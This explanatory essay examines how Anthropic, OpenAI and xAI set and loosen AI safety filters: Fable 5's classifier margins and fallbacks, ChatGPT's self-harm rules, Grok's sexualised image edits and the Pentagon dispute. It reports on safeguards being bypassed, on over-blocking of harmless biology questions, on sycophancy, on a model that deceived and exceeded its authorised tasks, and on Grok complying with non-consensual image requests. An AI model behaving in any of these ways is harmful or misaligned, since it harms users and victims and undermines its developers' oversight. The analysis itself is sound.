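Anthropic blocked dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and a band of probably harmless requests next to the ambiguous ones. It calls this band the safety margin. If the classifier slightly misjudges a request, or a user gets slightly past it, the request that gets through will probably come from this margin. The margin was much larger than in any of Anthropic's earlier launches, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

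The threshold formula shows why a company might do this. On the invented platform, the best threshold was 0.14 when a miss cost 1,000. If a miss costs 100,000, the best threshold falls to 0.0015, and the company should block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

Even that could be too lenient from the public's point of view, because Anthropic can't lose more than it is worth, and the victims of a biological weapon could lose far more than that.

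The cybersecurity screening has two stages. A small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. The probe and the second model together determine whether to block the conversation. When Anthropic ran 410 attempts at a standard test of exploiting browser bugs, the safeguards flagged 407, after an average of 27 turns. The test consists of openly offensive work, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards handle someone who disguises their purpose.

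### What happens after a block

In Anthropic's own apps, a block normally leads to a fallback:

1. A classifier flags the request, and Fable 5 stops responding.
2. The app sends the same request to a less capable model. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8. Biology requests now go to Opus 5.
3. The user sees a notice and an answer labelled with the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back.

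Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback. These refusals can interrupt automated work, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints about sessions that stopped mid-task. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user never typed can cause a block (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*).

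A strict threshold costs less when blocked requests fall back to Opus than when they are refused outright. Suppose the Opus answer brings in 50 instead of 100, halves the cost of annoying an honest customer, and gives a malicious customer no useful help. If a miss costs 1,000, the best threshold drops from 0.14 to about 0.07.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before Fable 5 has written anything. If the classifiers for biology, distillation or AI development block the request, the customer pays for it, and pays separately for any Opus answer. Anthropic doesn't charge for such blocks in other categories. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these three categories have its lowest false-positive rates, but it gives no figures. The charge may well deter attackers, but it also reduces Anthropic's financial reason to fix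 wrongful blocks.

### How often the safeguards triggered

Published figures for how much use the safeguards affected range from 0.03% to nearly 100%, because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| About 0.03% | Traffic affected by the original restriction on AI development alone |
| Less than 5% | Sessions in which the safeguards triggered |
| About 8% | Tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that fell back to Opus 4.8 |
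| Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI |

The second figure, from Anthropic's launch post, is the best estimate for ordinary use. It counts sessions, not requests. If 100 sessions contain 20 requests each and five of the sessions include one block, the safeguards have triggered in 5% of sessions but on only 0.25% of requests. But a block can also affect later requests, because a user who doesn't switch back gets the weaker model for the rest of the conversation. The Executive Brief's headline, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, misstates the figure, which covers blocks of every kind.

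Anthropic published the figure on launch day and called it early data, so it can't reflect much use by the general public. It also predates a stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added in July.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects the results in the last two rows, which come from outside testers. Artificial Analysis got a higher rate than Anthropic probably because its index includes many science questions, which accounted for most of the fallbacks. The Vals AI result shows how unevenly the blocks were distributed. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and Anthropic blocked all of them, the average would still be under 5%, but biologists would find the model useless for work.

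### Complaints, and an apology for a hidden limit

Anthropic expected complaints about the safeguards. Its product head, Dianne Penn, acknowledged in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that they might block some benign requests at first. According to The Executive Brief, the safeguards affected scientists, including Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation and reported a fallback in Anthropic's coding tool. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

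The restriction on AI development drew the angriest reaction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". When Fable 5 detected work on building frontier AI models, Anthropic would weaken its answers instead of switching to Opus, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

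Nathan Lambert, who researches open AI models, called the policy "appalling". In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reports that within a day an Anthropic spokesperson said "we made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. By 11 June the company had revised the system card, and users can now see when the safeguard triggers a fallback.

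A hidden limit is worse than an open one, and not only because it is less honest. Customers who don't know about the limit can't complain when it is applied by mistake, so Anthropic would have learned little about its false positives. They would presumably also have kept paying the full price, which removes most of the cost of a wrongful block from the threshold formula. When a company loses less from a wrongful block, it can block on weaker suspicion.

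The restriction also hindered Anthropic's competitors. The company says it worries about speeding up other developers whose models may lack comparable safeguards. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still lets itself use its best model for the same research. Mowshowitz thinks the motive was probably a mixture of safety and competition, and considers both legitimate. Because the blocks on AI development and distillation also protect Anthropic's business, they are weak evidence that it will sacrifice revenue.

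### Export controls and a stricter classifier

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained a list of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

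Anthropic played down the danger. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but dozens of security executives signed a letter taking a similar view. The letter described the capability as a normal feature of any model built to write secure code (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). One signatory, Chris Wysopal, argued that taking the model offline hurt defenders as well as attackers.

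The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day suspension. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Like Meta after Taiwan threatened fines, Anthropic changed its behaviour quickly once the government attached a heavy penalty to a miss. But Meta responded by checking advertisers' identities, which addressed a real cause of fraud, while Anthropic blocked more coding requests to stop what it described as routine defensive work. If that account is right, honest programmers put up with more interruptions for very little extra safety. A penalty triggered by one publicised failure encourages a company to prevent that particular failure, whether or not it is the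 most dangerous one.

### The August update: a looser threshold or a better classifier?

Anthropic began using a new biology classifier on 6 August and announced it the next day. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, although Constantin quotes one user's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still went to Opus 5.

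Anthropic retrained the classifier rather than only moving a threshold. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed topics from blocked ones, and asked experts for comments. It then created new training data from those rules for the retraining. Anthropic illustrated the update with a diagram in which the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moves towards the dangerous end.

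Most of the improvement probably came from the new rules. Anthropic had blocked nearly all biology on purpose, so the launch classifier was working as intended when it blocked a question about a blood test. But the new rules also required a more discerning classifier, because it is fairly easy to detect that a request concerns biology and much harder to separate an exam question about viruses from professional virology. If the launch classifier mainly measured how closely a request related to biology, raising its threshold would have let through the requests least related to biology, which aren't necessarily the safest.

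The 85% figure can't tell us whether the new classifier also misses more. Here are some invented error rates:

| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | 90% | 0.5% |
| August, if Anthropic only raised the threshold | 13.5% | 5% |
| August, if the classifier improved enough | 13.5% | 0.5% |

Harmless users would notice no difference between the last two rows, because wrongful blocks fall by 85% in both. To distinguish the two rows, Anthropic would have to run both classifiers on the same requests, with the same definition of harm, and publish how many harmful requests each one missed. If it also published how many the old classifier would have missed at a threshold loose enough to block only 13.5% of harmless requests, readers could see how much the retraining achieved.

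Anthropic gave no miss rate for either classifier in its August announcement. It said only that it had verified that the new one would "generally trigger" for harmful content and for dual-use research, meaning research that could help or harm. Its September post launching the next version of the model didn't give a miss rate either.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the fall in all biology fallbacks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the fall in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the classifier started missing dangerous requests, that would increase the first figure but not the second. The two could be nearly equal if almost everything the launch classifier blocked was a harmless basic question, which is plausible.

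### Looser rules for code and data

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and said it was responding to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. It expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

The company also called this a 60% reduction in false positives, which overstates how much the classifier improved. Part of the drop came from a decision to let people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had previously considered such requests ambiguous and blocked them deliberately, so those blocks weren't mistakes under the old rules. Finding vulnerabilities was also most of what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, and Anthropic was offering it as a feature less than three months after the government restricted the model over it. Anthropic still didn't let people use the model to write exploits.

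Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor.

The change to data retention got less attention than the filters but may matter as much. At the June launch, Anthropic required all business customers to let it keep their Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some businesses want an AI supplier to keep none of their data, so Anthropic developed, with help from more than 100 customers, a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud and runs automated safety checks there.

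That system was not ready in September. Until it was, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any retention. The classifiers presumably still checked each request, but for those customers Anthropic gave up the records it had wanted for catching slower attacks. This exception resembles the exemptions Facebook gave to valuable accounts, although large companies with known identities are probably less likely than anonymous users to misuse a model.

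### Verified access for professionals

Anthropic also addresses false positives by finding out who is asking, which can change the risk a great deal. Suppose the classifier gives a virology question a 1% chance of being malicious, above a threshold of 0.15%. If vetting the user makes malice 100 times less likely, the chance falls to about 0.01%, and the company can safely answer.

The Cyber Verification Program now lets security teams apply for models with weaker cybersecurity safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, lets biologists apply for models with weaker biology safeguards. Each programme removes only the safeguards relevant to the user's profession.

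Security professionals got access much sooner than biologists. Organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software, could use Mythos 5 from the first day, except during the suspension. Anthropic said in June that some biomedical researchers would join a similar scheme "in the coming weeks". In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* still described life-science research as blocked in the company's most capable model. By September the first biologists had enrolled, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says both groups can now apply for the latest version and lists a price 20% below that of Mythos 5.

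Verified access is easier to defend than an exemption based on spending, because a biologist's credentials are much better evidence about risk than a large budget is. But it still favours established institutions, since a graduate student or a small laboratory abroad may have equally good reasons for wanting access and find them much harder to prove.

Anthropic also checks many of its own judgements about how dangerous its models are. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although outsiders had assessed other kinds of risk.

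### What the restraint cost

The blocks arguably had serious drawbacks. Anthropic describes biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good, yet it made its best model nearly useless to professional biologists for months. The safeguards also lowered the model's scores in public comparisons. On a test of business workflows that Anthropic published in September, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Opus 5 scored 26.9%, probably in part because Fable 5 got zero on every task where its safeguards intervened.

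But fallback limited how much business Anthropic lost by blocking. Most sessions never triggered it, and those that did went to Opus 4.8, a very good model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Opus 4.8 was the next-best model on the Artificial Analysis index in June, only four points behind Fable 5. Customers who wanted something better for biology had few alternatives.

How much revenue Anthropic gave up also depends on the alternative. The broad block earned it money compared with waiting for a precise classifier, because it could sell Fable 5 to programmers and everyone else weeks or months earlier. (It had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch.) But the block gave up sales to scientists that Anthropic could have made by launching on the same day with the narrow biology filter from its earlier models. Anthropic turned down that option before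 the government imposed any export controls, so the biology block is evidence of restraint, though it probably cost the company fairly little.

A reputation for safety might also win customers, but there is less evidence for this. Strong safeguards clearly helped with the US government, which let Fable 5 back on sale after its testers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Businesses seem to have pushed mainly for lower prices, more privacy and fewer blocks.

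The complaints don't show that customers left. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, speculated to Roytburg that foreign customers might gradually move to domestic models, but because of the export controls rather than the classifiers. The Pentagon was moving work away from Anthropic at the time because of a separate dispute over military use. Anthropic's total revenue wouldn't show whether customers left because of the classifiers, since the suspension, the price cuts and the new models all came within a few months of one another.

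Anthropic could measure for itself how much revenue the blocks had cost. It introduced the August biology classifier on its own apps and platform first, and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later. If spending by health and biology customers rose on Anthropic's platform before the later release but stayed flat on the cloud services, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of that loss.

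## OpenAI and xAI: refusal rules in consumer chatbots

OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok serve the general public, and their most disputed rules concern suicide, emotional attachment and sex, whereas Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 mostly interrupted scientists and programmers. A chatbot that refuses too readily can turn away someone in distress or an adult with a lawful request. But both companies also have a commercial reason to be lenient, because people may use a chatbot more if it rarely refuses.

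### OpenAI's rules on self-harm

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, barred them from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models were supposed to listen, urge the person to seek support and point to crisis services.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, took his own life. In an amended complaint that October, they allege that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told ChatGPT to respond to discussion of suicide with "I can't answer that". They say the company replaced this rule, days before it launched GPT-4o, with an instruction not to end such conversations. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care.

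The Raines argue that OpenAI wanted to keep people talking. By their count, Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April, the month he died. The share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. But a teenager in worsening distress might have talked to ChatGPT more under any rule, so these figures don't establish the effect of the rule change.

There is also a good non-commercial reason for the 2024 rule. A flat refusal could make a suicidal person feel rejected just after confiding in the chatbot, and it wouldn't direct them to help.

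An April 2025 update to GPT-4o is better evidence that the wish to please users affected safety. The update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said it had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also said it had launched the update because users in a trial liked it, even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the trial users had also been more likely to come back each day.

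OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In its court response, it blamed his misuse of ChatGPT and said that he had been suicidal before he used it and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The Raines describe other messages in which ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a suicide note. Both accounts of the messages could be accurate. If the Raines' account is accurate, ChatGPT broke even the looser rule, and the main failure was in enforcing it.

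### Risk scores that led to no action

According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The Raines say that nobody intervened and that ChatGPT never ended the conversation.

ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. One explanation is commercial, since copyright owners can sue for large sums and often do. Another is that refusing to print lyrics does little harm, while cutting off a suicidal person might do a lot. OpenAI also said in August 2025 that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

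In the same post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and said it was adjusting their thresholds. It also admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

A threshold applied to each message separately also ignores evidence from a user's other messages. If a system acts only on scores of 0.95 or higher, a user who sends 23 messages that score 0.90 never triggers it, although the pattern is much more alarming than any single message. Counting high-scoring messages for each account would catch this. It would also flag a novelist who is writing about suicide, so the right response might be human review rather than a block.

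### Switching paying users to a safer model

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of crisis in a given week. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

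OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. The groups can also overlap, so we shouldn't add them up.

OpenAI had begun sending sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The company said this kind of model follows safety rules more consistently. In late September, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT was switching models when they wrote about their feelings. Many objected that they were paying for a particular model and that adults should be free to use it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked. Anthropic's apps, by contrast, label fallback answers automatically.

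The objections are understandable because crises are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a router caught 90% of these and wrongly switched 1% of the rest, it would switch 450 messages correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. About 96% of the switches would seem pointless to the user, but the router could still be worthwhile because a mistaken switch does much less harm than a missed crisis.

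The routing is fairly good evidence of restraint, because it annoyed paying customers and reasoning models generally cost more to run. The main commercial explanation is that OpenAI was protecting itself from more lawsuits, since it announced the plan a week after the Raines sued.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days after they protested. The company may have wanted to keep those subscribers, but some people were also distressed at suddenly losing a model they were attached to. GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the Raine lawsuit, remained a paid feature until OpenAI retired it in February 2026, when only about 0.1% of users chose it on a given day.

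In October 2025, OpenAI also extended the Model Spec's guidance to cover delusions and mania, and told its models not to encourage users to depend on them at the expense of their relationships with other people. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77%.

That same month, according to the New York Times, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. If the report is accurate, managers thought safety was hurting the business. The report doesn't show that they relaxed any rule on self-harm in response.

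### The plan to allow erotica

The 2024 Model Spec barred sexual content by default, but OpenAI said it was exploring whether to allow some in age-appropriate settings. In February 2025, the company made clearer exceptions for creative, scientific and similar contexts.

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, could now safely relax most of those restrictions, and wanted to "treat adult users like adults".

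That is a reasonable principle, because blocking lawful fiction also harms people, mostly writers and readers. But OpenAI knew the change could make money. Two months earlier, the interviewer Cleo Abram had asked Altman for a decision that was good for the world but bad for OpenAI's growth, and he answered that the company hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT.

OpenAI postponed the launch to early 2026. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's advisers on well-being had opposed the plan, and that its age-prediction software had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would have given them access to the feature. OpenAI could have demanded stronger evidence of adulthood, but it would then have treated more adults as teenagers until they proved their age.

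Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. According to the newspaper, staff were worried and the company wanted more research on the effects of sexual chats, but investors were also uneasy and OpenAI was concentrating on its core products. The decision shows that a company can drop a profitable-looking feature when it threatens the rest of the business. It's weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up revenue purely to protect users.

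### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a more expensive decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters quotes safety chief Saachi Jain as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

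This decision was about a whole model, so we can infer little from it about where OpenAI sets its classifier thresholds. But it worked in a similar way, because the company compared a test result with a standard and gave up sales when the model failed.

Commercial and legal motives could explain part of it. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already in legal trouble. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation, announced in August, into an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The state subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, the day after Reuters' report.

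Even so, OpenAI held back a finished product in a very competitive market. The cost was probably limited, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. To judge how strict the standard was, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results and how far short the model fell.

### How Grok came to undress strangers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took nearly the opposite approach to sexual content. It built a "spicy mode" into Grok's image tools to generate explicit material, and California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) says that the company used this mode in its marketing.

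Grok is also part of X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photos of real people, with prompts such as "put her in a bikini". Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that researchers found it was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. In one analysis of 20,000 images from the week after Christmas, more than half showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children.

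*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this estimate from a sample of sexualised images that appeared to show children. Not every image would necessarily be illegal everywhere.

The scale of the problem is less surprising given the size of Grok's safety team. The team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. By the end of the year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, or about 30 to 40 million per team member.

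### What a paywall does for safety

On 8 January 2026, Grok's account announced that image generation and editing were now "limited to paying subscribers". The post linked to a page selling subscriptions, SpaceDaily reports. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that X had merely made the ability to create unlawful images "a premium service".

X defended the change as a way to hold people accountable. Jonathan Lewis, its UK managing director, called it "an extra layer of protection" because it linked the tool to identifiable subscribers, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*.

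This argument has some merit because subscribers have given X a name and payment details, as Holyrood notes, so the police have a better chance of finding them. That could deter some people, but it doesn't stop the image from being made, and the victim may suffer as soon as it appears. Payment is also weaker evidence of a user's identity than X has sometimes implied. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the blue checkmark, which users can buy, a misleading sign that an account was verified (Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

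A paywall also shuts out everyone who won't pay. If 2% of an image tool's users subscribe, and subscribers are five times as likely as the average user to abuse it, requiring payment still cuts the number of abusers by 90%. A news report reposted by LexisNexis (2026) described a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes after the change. However, X told Campaign Asia that subscribers weren't allowed to put people in revealing clothing either, so a tighter content rule may explain some of the decline.

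However, charging for a feature makes it more expensive to restrict later. Suppose a miss costs the company 200 and a wrongful block costs it 50 on top of any lost revenue. Under the threshold formula, the best threshold is 0.20 for a user who brings in no revenue and 0.60 for a subscriber who pays 100 and would leave if blocked. Meta's penalty bids had a similar problem, because Meta earned more from each suspected scammer who was willing to pay.

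X could have required a free identity check instead, which would have made users at least as accountable as the paywall did, without earning X anything from the tool. But an identity check would have taken longer to build, while X already had a subscription system that it could switch on within hours. That difference in speed justifies using a paywall for a few days, but not keeping it permanently.

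### Blocks for everyone, with exceptions

About a week after the paywall, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", for subscribers as well as free users. X blocked generating images of real people in such clothing only in places where it's illegal, according to DW.

That exception matches the company's legal risk more closely than it matches the harm. A woman in London is harmed just as much if the person who makes a sexualised picture of her lives in a country that allows it. Meta's identity checks in Taiwan had the same limitation, since they protected people mainly where regulators had threatened fines.

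People who didn't subscribe could still use the image tool on Grok's separate app and website after the paywall began. The Washington Times (2026) found on 15 January that free users could also still alter pictures on X itself by clicking an edit button.

Reuters reporters then tested the new block by asking Grok to alter photos of people and telling it that those people had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 later that month. Rival chatbots refused the same requests. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June.

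The evidence about motive differs for each of xAI's decisions:

| Decision | Commercial explanation | Other explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch with weak safeguards | xAI advertised "spicy mode", and Virginia alleges that it wanted users for a "lagging product" | xAI may have favoured fewer restrictions on principle, or its tiny safety team may have missed the risk |
| Paywall on X | The notice linked to a page selling subscriptions | Subscribers are easier to identify, and free access elsewhere undercut any sales drive |
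| Block on editing real people | Britain had opened an investigation that could lead to large fines | X called non-consensual nudity unacceptable and applied the block to subscribers too |

The commercial explanation is strongest for the launch, because xAI openly marketed Grok as permissive. Virginia's claim about why xAI did this comes from a lawsuit that no court has decided (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). According to Le Monde, French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. The paywall looks more like a hurried response to public anger than a plan to profit from abuse, since X left free ways around it and soon stopped selling the most harmful use. Nobody outside the company knows how many subscriptions the paywall produced.

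### What regulators have decided

Nearly a year later, no regulator in Britain, the EU or California has announced a final decision on Grok's images.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January. In February, it determined that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The investigation therefore covers Grok on X but not the separate app, which stayed free after the paywall. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). By then, X had fixed a fault, unrelated to the reports about Grok, that let some unverified users see pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it must first issue a provisional finding, which it hasn't done.

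The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok as a risk, and that X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The case was still open on 3 December.

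Meanwhile, a new EU rule may matter more. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems designed to make non-consensual sexual images. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). A company with weak safeguards can therefore break the law even if it never intended its tool for this use. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026). Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it hadn't yet enforced the existing one.

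California's attorney general ordered xAI on 16 January to stop creating and spreading the images and gave it five days to report what it was doing. Barmann had seen no update from the state by late November.

Virginia and Oregon went further and sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, on 23 November. The company responded that such images have "no place on X or in Grok" and that the people who try to make them should be prosecuted. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, so 10,000 violations would cost $25 million. A few extra safety staff would have cost far less than the legal risks connected with Grok, which SpaceX put at more than €460 million when it prepared to list on the stock market this year, according to Clubic.

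## Anthropic and the Pentagon: when a large customer wants the limits removed

In February 2026, the US Defense Department told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Claude from military systems. Taiwan had made Meta stricter by threatening to fine it for scam ads it missed. The US government, by contrast, made it expensive for Anthropic to refuse a customer that wanted fewer limits.

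The contract at stake was worth about one day of Anthropic's current revenue, but the government could threaten far more than the contract.

### Two limits that no software enforced

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next, based mostly on undisputed facts.

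Anthropic's rules for military users were already much looser than its rules for the public. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

These two limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic was relying on the department to honor them. The government version of Claude scores prompts for risk but has no threshold at which it blocks anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't change a model or switch it off once the military is running it.

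Looser rules for a government agency can be reasonable for the same reason that verified access for biologists can be. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this because safeguards meant for anonymous users were blocking a public health body.

### The demand and the threat

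In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" into every contract for AI services.

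Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the government would have little reason to demand Claude from a company it considered a supply-chain risk.

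Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, after offering to help the department move to another supplier. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company.

The two sides were still negotiating after Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Anthropic may therefore have been more flexible about the wording of its limits than its public refusal suggested.

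### Why the military might reject a vendor's limits

The department's best argument is that the government should decide what the military can do, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, while Anthropic is unelected. If each supplier wrote its own rules, what the military could do would depend on which company made the tool it was using, and another company's rules might be much worse than Anthropic's. Amodei accepted part of this argument and said publicly that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies.

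Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit, which would be unworkable in combat. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, from media reports in the court record, as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the exchange made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the officials had misunderstood, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

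Anthropic can't interfere with a model that the military is already running, but the military will want newer models, which Anthropic trains. A company with strong views about war could, even in good faith, build those views into the next version. But this concern applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in itself than other equally opaque models. The department and its cloud providers also test each version before approving it.

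### Why Anthropic kept them

Anthropic argues that Claude isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A use can be lawful even if a model can't do it safely. Suppose a system scans 10,000 people, of whom ten are enemy fighters, and judges each person correctly 99% of the time. It would flag about ten fighters and 100 civilians. A person reviewing each flag could catch many of those mistakes, but a fully autonomous weapon would attack without that check.

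A supplier that has tested its product extensively is well placed to judge whether it is fit for a particular job, and Anthropic could lift the limit when its models improve. The department can run its own tests, but the phrase "all lawful uses" doesn't require it to show that a model is fit for the job.

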